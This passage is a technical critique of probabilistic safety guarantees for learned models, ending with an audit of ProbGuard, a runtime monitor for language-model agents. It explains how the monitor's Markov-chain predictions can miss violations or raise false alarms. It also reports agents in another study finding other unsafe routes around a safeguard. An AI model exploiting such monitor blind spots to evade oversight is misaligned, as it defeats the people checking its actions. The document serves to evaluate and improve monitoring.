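Lavaei and colleagues test the method on a simulated jet engine compressor with two state variables. They need 553,559 sampled states, with 783 repetitions for each expected value. With the same constants, every additional state variable would multiply the number of sampled states by about 235. They report 98% confidence that the engine and its model have at least a 90% probability of staying within 0.7 of each other for five steps.

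The printed numbers do not support the 90%. The learned function is 16 plus 0.01 times the squared distance, so it is almost constant. The states lie in a unit square, where the squared distance can be nearly 2, so the first condition limits α to about 8. With ψ = 0.047, the formula gives (16 + 0.235) / (8 × 0.49), or about 4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The engine probably stays that close to its model, since its state changes very little in five steps, but the learned function doesn't prove it.

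A distance of 0.7 would be too large to show safety anyway. The method shrinks the safe region by the allowed distance, and the center of this square is only 0.5 from the edge, so none of the region would remain.

Sampling error in the transition probabilities adds another term, 2 · k · n · e, where k is the number of steps, n is the number of cells and e is the error allowed in each probability. With 400 cells and five steps, keeping this term below 0.1 requires knowing every transition probability to within 0.000025. For the jet engine, Lavaei and colleagues instead fit a noise distribution to 100,000 data points and build the finite model from that distribution, without a confidence bound on the fit.

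### States that only look alike

An engineer may shrink a learned model by merging states whose estimated transition probabilities are equal or nearly equal. Suppose the logs contain 100,000 steps in each of two standby modes, with one case of overheating in the second mode and none in the first. If the engineer merges the modes and keeps the first mode's probabilities, the model never overheats, even though the real system may be almost certain to overheat eventually in the second mode.

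The bisimilarity distance measures this kind of difference without a time limit. Two states with different labels are at distance 1. For any other pair, the distance is the lowest probability, over all couplings, that the two runs ever show different labels. It is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar, and it bounds the difference in the probability of eventually reaching any label. But it can jump after a tiny change in the transition probabilities. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states, s, t and u, where t and u are at distance 0.05 from s. An engineer who can accept an error of 0.1 might calculate a probability for s and use it for t and u. After such a change, the distance from s to t is still close to 0.05, but the distance from s to u is 1.

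Two coin examples from the 2025 paper in which Fatmi and colleagues introduced robust bisimilarity show when a small bias has a small or large effect on the distance. In the first, one person tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails, and another does the same with a slightly biased coin. Both soon reach the same final state, so a small bias has little time to matter. If the bias is b, the distance is at most 2b. In the second, both people keep tossing forever. Any bias, however small, changes the long-run share of tails, so the distance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the coin is biased.

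Two states are robustly bisimilar if some coupling brings them to the same state with probability 1. From then on, any error in the estimated probabilities affects both runs equally. The 2025 paper proved that robust bisimilarity is enough to prevent a jump for bisimilar states, and the 2026 paper proves that it is also necessary. For states at any distance D, a jump is impossible if and only if some coupling brings them to the same state with probability 1 − D. The remaining probability D is the chance that the two runs ever show different labels, so such a coupling leaves no chance that they stay forever in different states with matching labels.

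This condition gives a polynomial-time test. The test first marks all pairs that are bisimilar but not robustly bisimilar. It then marks any other pair for which every best coupling has some chance of moving to a marked pair, and repeats this step until it finds no more pairs to mark. The unmarked pairs are the ones whose distance can't jump.

Fatmi and colleagues built the test into PRISM, a widely used model checker, and ran it on standard benchmark models. In most of them, no pair was at risk and the test finished almost immediately, but in others most pairs were at risk. In a 173-state model of a file-transfer protocol, the distance was safe from jumps for only 8.3% of pairs. Calculating the distances for that model took 22 seconds, and the test took another 18. The test was faster than the distance calculation on all but one of the benchmarks. The distance calculation limits the method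 to small models, and the largest one with pairs at risk had 173 states.

Robust bisimilarity can be computed without the distances, so the 2025 experiments could use larger models. These experiments show how much of the usual reduction in size depends on exact probabilities.

| Model | States | After merging bisimilar states | After merging only robustly bisimilar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer protocol | 1,349 | 10 | 711 |
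| Crowds protocol | 1,198 | 41 | 505 |
| Set isolation | 8,196 | 19 | 27 |

For a model with estimated probabilities, the last column is the safer choice. With that choice, the file-transfer model is 71 times larger than after ordinary merging, but still about half its original size.

The test gives only a yes-or-no result. It doesn't show how far the distance could jump or how accurate the estimates must be to keep the change small, and Fatmi and colleagues leave the size of the jump to future work. The test also allows for errors that add new transitions, so some of the marked pairs may be harmless if the engineer knows for certain which transitions are possible. With a fixed horizon the problem disappears, because 1 − (1 − ε)^k shrinks to zero along with ε.

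The test also does not check for missing variables, because it takes the list of states as given. The pooled camera chain passes the test for every pair of states because no two are bisimilar, yet it underestimates the crash probability.

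## Judging a published guarantee: a monitor for language-model agents

Readers of a published guarantee have to work out which of these errors it covers. ProbGuard, a monitor for agents built on language models, is a useful case because it comes with both a theorem and experiments. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) first described the monitor under that earlier name and was then revised for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference. The monitor learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, uses it to predict how likely the current run is to stay safe, and intervenes if that probability is too low.

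An auditor should first check what the theorem treats as the true system, then whether the agent can be such a system, and only then whether there were enough runs. If the agent can't be the Markov chain that the theorem assumes, there is no true chain for the learned model to match, however many runs there were.

### How ProbGuard works

1. Collect runs of the agent on a random selection of tasks and environments.
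2. Choose yes-or-no predicates, such as "the fork is in the microwave". Each combination of answers is an abstract state. Write rules for which states and transitions are possible.
3. Count the transitions and add 1 to the count of every possible one, including those that never occurred. Divide by the new total for each state.
4. During operation, find the agent's current abstract state and calculate the chain's probability of staying safe from there. If it is below a threshold θ, stop the run, ask the user, or prompt the agent to reconsider.

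The extra counts in step 3, called Laplace smoothing, keep rare transitions from getting a probability of zero. Their effect is large when data are scarce. If the logs show a state ten times, always with the same successor, and the rules allow four successors, the observed transition gets a probability of 11/14, or 0.79, and each of the other three gets 0.07.

In an example from the 2025 version, the unsafe state is a metal fork inside a running microwave. In the learned chain, the probability of reaching this state is 0.04 from the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside the microwave. With a limit of 0.05, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent puts the fork in, two steps before the accident.

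The 2025 algorithm also ignores any logged transition that the rules classify as impossible. An auditor should ask how many transitions it ignored, since each one suggests that a rule or a predicate is wrong.

### The bound behind the theorem

The theorem is a PAC guarantee that the learned chain's probability of a violation is within ε of the true chain's. Wang and Sun base the proof on a 2020 bound by Bazille and colleagues on how much small errors in the transition probabilities can change the probability of eventually reaching a given state.

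The shift can be large. Suppose a car in traffic collides with probability 0.00001 per time step, arrives with the same probability, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its probability of eventually colliding is 0.5. If a learned chain instead uses 0.000015 for collision and 0.000005 for arrival, each estimate is off by only five in a million, but the chain's probability of an eventual collision is 0.75.

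The conditioning number measures this sensitivity. Choose a set of target states, and call a state undecided if the chain might reach the target from there but isn't certain to. Let ℓ be the smallest number of steps that gives the chain some chance of leaving the undecided states from every one of them, and let c be the smallest such chance. The conditioning number B is the largest value of ℓ / c over all choices of target. If the true and learned chains allow exactly the same transitions, and the absolute errors in each row add up to at most η, then

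|true probability − learned probability| ≤ B · η.

For the car, ℓ is 1 and c is 0.00002, so B is 50,000. The errors add up to 0.00001, so the bound is 0.5, twice the actual difference of 0.25. The chain takes at most ℓ / c steps on average to leave the undecided states, so this bound has the same form as the earlier one for similar states, which multiplied a one-step tolerance by the expected length of a run.

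An auditor can calculate B from the learned chain. Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the number of visits that each state needs grows with the square of B. It is

(1.1 · B)² · H,

where H is the number of visits needed to estimate the state's transition probabilities to within ε, and the factor 1.1 leaves room for the effect of smoothing. One sample of this size covers every property in CTL, a logic for statements such as "the agent never leaves the stove unattended". No finite sample can do the same for linear temporal logic, because some properties in that language magnify even a tiny error in a single transition.

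The 2025 version left out B. Its example has ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, which makes H about 1,087. Wang and Sun treated that many visits as enough to guarantee the final prediction. If B were 10, each state would need about 132,000 visits.

The 2026 version includes B, but one step of its proof still needs repair. That step limits the error in each transition probability, while the bound depends on the combined error of a row. Suppose a state has four successors with a true probability of 0.25 each, two of them unsafe. If the learned values are 0.26 for the unsafe ones and 0.24 for the others, no entry is off by more than 0.01, but the risk is off by 0.02. B is 1 here, so the printed inequality would limit the risk error to 0.01. A larger sample fixes this, so the problem is minor compared with the choice of states.

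### What is the "true" chain?

Wang and Sun assume in their proof that an unknown Markov chain with the same states as the learned chain governs the agent's behavior. With three predicates, the assumed agent therefore has at most eight states. A real agent also has a prompt, a memory and surroundings, which are hidden variables unless a predicate records them.

If the agent is such a chain, the theorem compares the model with the agent. Otherwise, it can at best compare the model with a chain of averages that depend on how the engineer collected the runs.

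The sampling argument has a similar weakness. In the 2025 version, Wang and Sun assume that transitions are independent draws from fixed distributions. They call this assumption idealized but justified in practice, because each run starts with a fresh task and environment. Fresh starts make whole runs independent, but the steps within a run still share a task. An agent told to heat a fork and one told to clean a table can be in the same abstract state but have very different chances of an accident. The 2026 household experiments avoid this problem by learning a separate chain for each task.

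The chain also describes how the agent behaves without the monitor. Once ProbGuard prompts the agent to reconsider, the agent may behave differently, and the learned probabilities may no longer apply.

### Are its states Markovian?

Wang and Sun describe an agent's actions as depending on its interaction history, and their 2025 pseudocode passes a record of the run so far to the agent's planner. The chain, however, predicts the future from the current predicates alone. This works only if the predicates capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. *ATLAS* says only that such explicit states "may satisfy the Markov property".

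One of Wang and Sun's examples shows what can go wrong. In it, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The three predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least the set time".

The following numbers are invented. The limit is ten minutes, and the stove stays on during every trip. Of all trips, 90% last 5 minutes and 10% last 15. Until the limit, every minute of every trip belongs to the same abstract state, "stove on, agent away, less than ten minutes". In ten typical trips, the agent spends 9 × 5 + 10 = 55 minutes in this state. Nine of those minutes end with a return to the kitchen, one ends with a violation, and 45 are followed by another minute in the same state. Ignoring smoothing, the learned chain therefore gives a safe return a probability of

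(9/55) / (9/55 + 1/55) = 0.9

in every minute of the trip.

The chain's estimate of 0.9 is correct for the first five minutes. But an agent that is still away in minute six must be on a long trip, so a violation is certain. The chain still puts its chance of staying safe at 0.9, even in minute ten. With θ = 0.7, the example value that Wang and Sun use for this rule, the monitor never intervenes before the violation. With θ = 0.95, it interrupts every trip in the first minute, including the 90% that are harmless. No threshold makes it wait until minute six to intervene, because the estimate never changes during a trip. More data would not help, because the estimate would stay close to 0.9. After 10,000 trips, the 95% interval for the chance of a safe return would run from about 0.894 to 0.906.

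For driving rules with a time limit, Wang and Sun combine the learned chain with a countdown, so that the monitor can track the time left. This would help with the stove, but the transition probabilities would still come from a chain learned without a clock. In ten typical trips, the agent is away for a total of 60 minutes and returns ten times, so that chain gives it a 1/6 chance of returning in any minute. The chance of ten minutes without a return is then (5/6)¹⁰, or 0.16. A better method is to include a minute count in the states before learning the chain, so that each minute has its own transition probabilities.

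| Minute of the trip | True chance of staying safe | Clock predicate only | Countdown added after learning | Minutes counted before learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0 |

If the countdown were added after learning and θ = 0.7, the monitor would interrupt every trip in minute five, just before most of them end. If the minutes were counted before learning, it would interrupt only long trips, in minute six.

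That last model needs more data, because only about three of every 30 trips reach minute six. If all three continue, Laplace smoothing still gives the agent a 1/5 chance of returning in each later minute. The predicted chance of staying safe from minute six would then be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, although no logged agent returned after that point.

Tests on the logs can reveal this kind of error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a method for agent logs that accepts a learned chain only if it passes two checks. The first tests whether adding the previous state to the model improves its predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. The second compares the predicted times to success with the observed ones. In 15 simulated datasets whose transitions depended on the previous state, the first check rejected the chain every time, while the second never did.

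The timing check would work well for the stove, because every trip that ends in time lasts five minutes, but the chain predicts that more than half of such trips last four minutes or less. If either check fails, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends drawing no conclusions from the chain until someone revises the states or the model. The method's validation used simulated Markov chains, so it doesn't show that real agents would pass the checks.

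### Were there enough runs?

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and Sun report the following requirements. They used 30 runs per scenario in both domains.

| Domain | Estimation method | Conditioning number | Runs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household agents | Laplace smoothing | 1.0 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 |
| Cars | Raw frequencies | Not needed for this weaker guarantee | 185 to 1,016 |

The experiments therefore used only one-sixth of even the lowest required number of runs. Wang and Sun acknowledge the shortfall, but argue that the larger samples are for formal certification and that the monitor works well in practice with fewer runs.

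They use raw frequencies for cars because they cannot obtain the stronger guarantee. A car stays in the same abstract state from one time step to the next with a probability above 0.999. With smoothing, the car model's conditioning number is between 10 million and 100 million.

The weaker guarantee has an advantage that is easy to overlook. If every logged run ends in a recorded outcome, a chain with raw frequencies gives a probability of eventual violation from the start that exactly equals the share of logged runs with a violation. This is true even if the states aren't Markovian, because a run leaves each intermediate state as often as it enters it. The number of independent runs needed to estimate one such share is at most

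ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 184.4,

which rounds up to 185. An engineer could get the same guarantee by counting violations, without building a chain. But it covers only the risk at the start of a run, whereas a monitor has to know the risk in the middle. In the stove example, the value of 0.9 is right when the trip starts and wrong in minute six.

By the same formula, 30 runs determine the overall risk only to within about 0.25. Even if none of the 30 had a violation, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be nearly 0.1. A full sample would still leave an error of up to 0.1, which is large for a monitor with θ = 0.9. If the predicted safety were 0.92, the true value could be as low as 0.82.

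The amount of data also limits where ProbGuard can be used. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reproduces the method on general agent logs, for which nobody had written predicates, using the agent's current activity as the state. The states had too few visits for reliable estimates. This suggests that the method depends heavily on good predicates, though the reproduction did not test it with them.

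### What does the guarantee exclude?

Wang and Sun list the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their results. They explain that incomplete or overly coarse predicates may omit delayed effects and history-dependent behavior, which would bias the transition probabilities and risk estimates. They write that their PAC guarantees "do not cover misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction".

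In the stove example, this exclusion covers the entire error from minute six onward. The exclusion is not stated in the theorem, so someone who reads only the theorem could easily take it as a guarantee about the agent.

To account for abstraction error, an engineer would need a limit on how much the situations in one abstract state can differ, as in the combined bound for learned chains. In the stove example, minute five of a short trip always ends with a return and minute ten of a long trip always ends with a violation. These situations differ by 1, the largest possible amount, so the limit would not help unless the engineer first changed the predicates.

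### Do the experiments show that it helps?

A monitor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, and the results of testing an agent with the monitor don't depend on the theorem. Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard in simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
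| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Prompt the agent to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also stopped the agent from completing most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Prompting the agent to reconsider gave a better balance, with 65% fewer unsafe runs and 20% fewer completed tasks. In the 2025 version, AgentSpec, which enforces fixed safety rules, reduced unsafe runs to 19.79% without lowering the completion rate.

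A run can complete its task and also be unsafe, so these figures don't give the share of tasks the agent completed safely. That share could be from about 19% to 59% without a monitor and from about 34% to 48% with prompting, so the monitor may have raised or lowered it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* uses safe completion as its main measure of such systems. It describes another study in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, though, the agents in that study finished under 5% of their tasks without an error or a violation, because they found other unsafe routes.

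The survey also cites ProbGuard's 65% reduction, but notes that it comes from one study of household agents. The survey gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

For cars, longer warnings came with more false alarms. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, came at θ = 0.7, the strictest setting. The false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100% at that setting, 75% at θ = 0.5 and zero at θ = 0.3. But in the 2025 results, the setting equivalent to θ = 0.3 gave advance warning in only one of seven scenarios, by 0.35 seconds.

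The predicted risks for a left-turn scenario help explain the false alarms. The chain gives a collision risk of 42% when the car is moving and nobody with priority is ahead, 47% when it is almost stationary, and 57% when it is moving and a vehicle with priority is ahead. With θ = 0.7, the monitor intervenes whenever the risk exceeds 30%, so it would intervene in all three states. An auditor should take drives not used to learn the chain and check whether about 42% of those that pass through the first state end in a collision.

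### How to word the guarantee

An accurate statement would present the Markov property as an assumption and specify what the confidence level covers. With a large enough sample, Wang and Sun's theorem, once repaired, would support wording like this:

> We assume the agent, without the monitor, follows a Markov chain whose states are the combinations of our predicates, and that our list of possible transitions is correct. If so, with 95% confidence over the sampling of runs, the predicted probability of a violation from any state is within 0.1 of the true probability, for tasks and environments like those we sampled. The 95% does not cover the choice of predicates. We tested the Markov assumption on separate runs and report the results below.

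The household experiments had too few runs for that claim, but they support a different one:

> We learned each chain from 30 runs, which is fewer than the theorem requires, so we give no formal guarantee for this monitor. In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider when the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs from 40.63% to 14.07%. It also reduced completed tasks from 59.38% to 47.74%. We did not measure how many tasks the agent completed safely.
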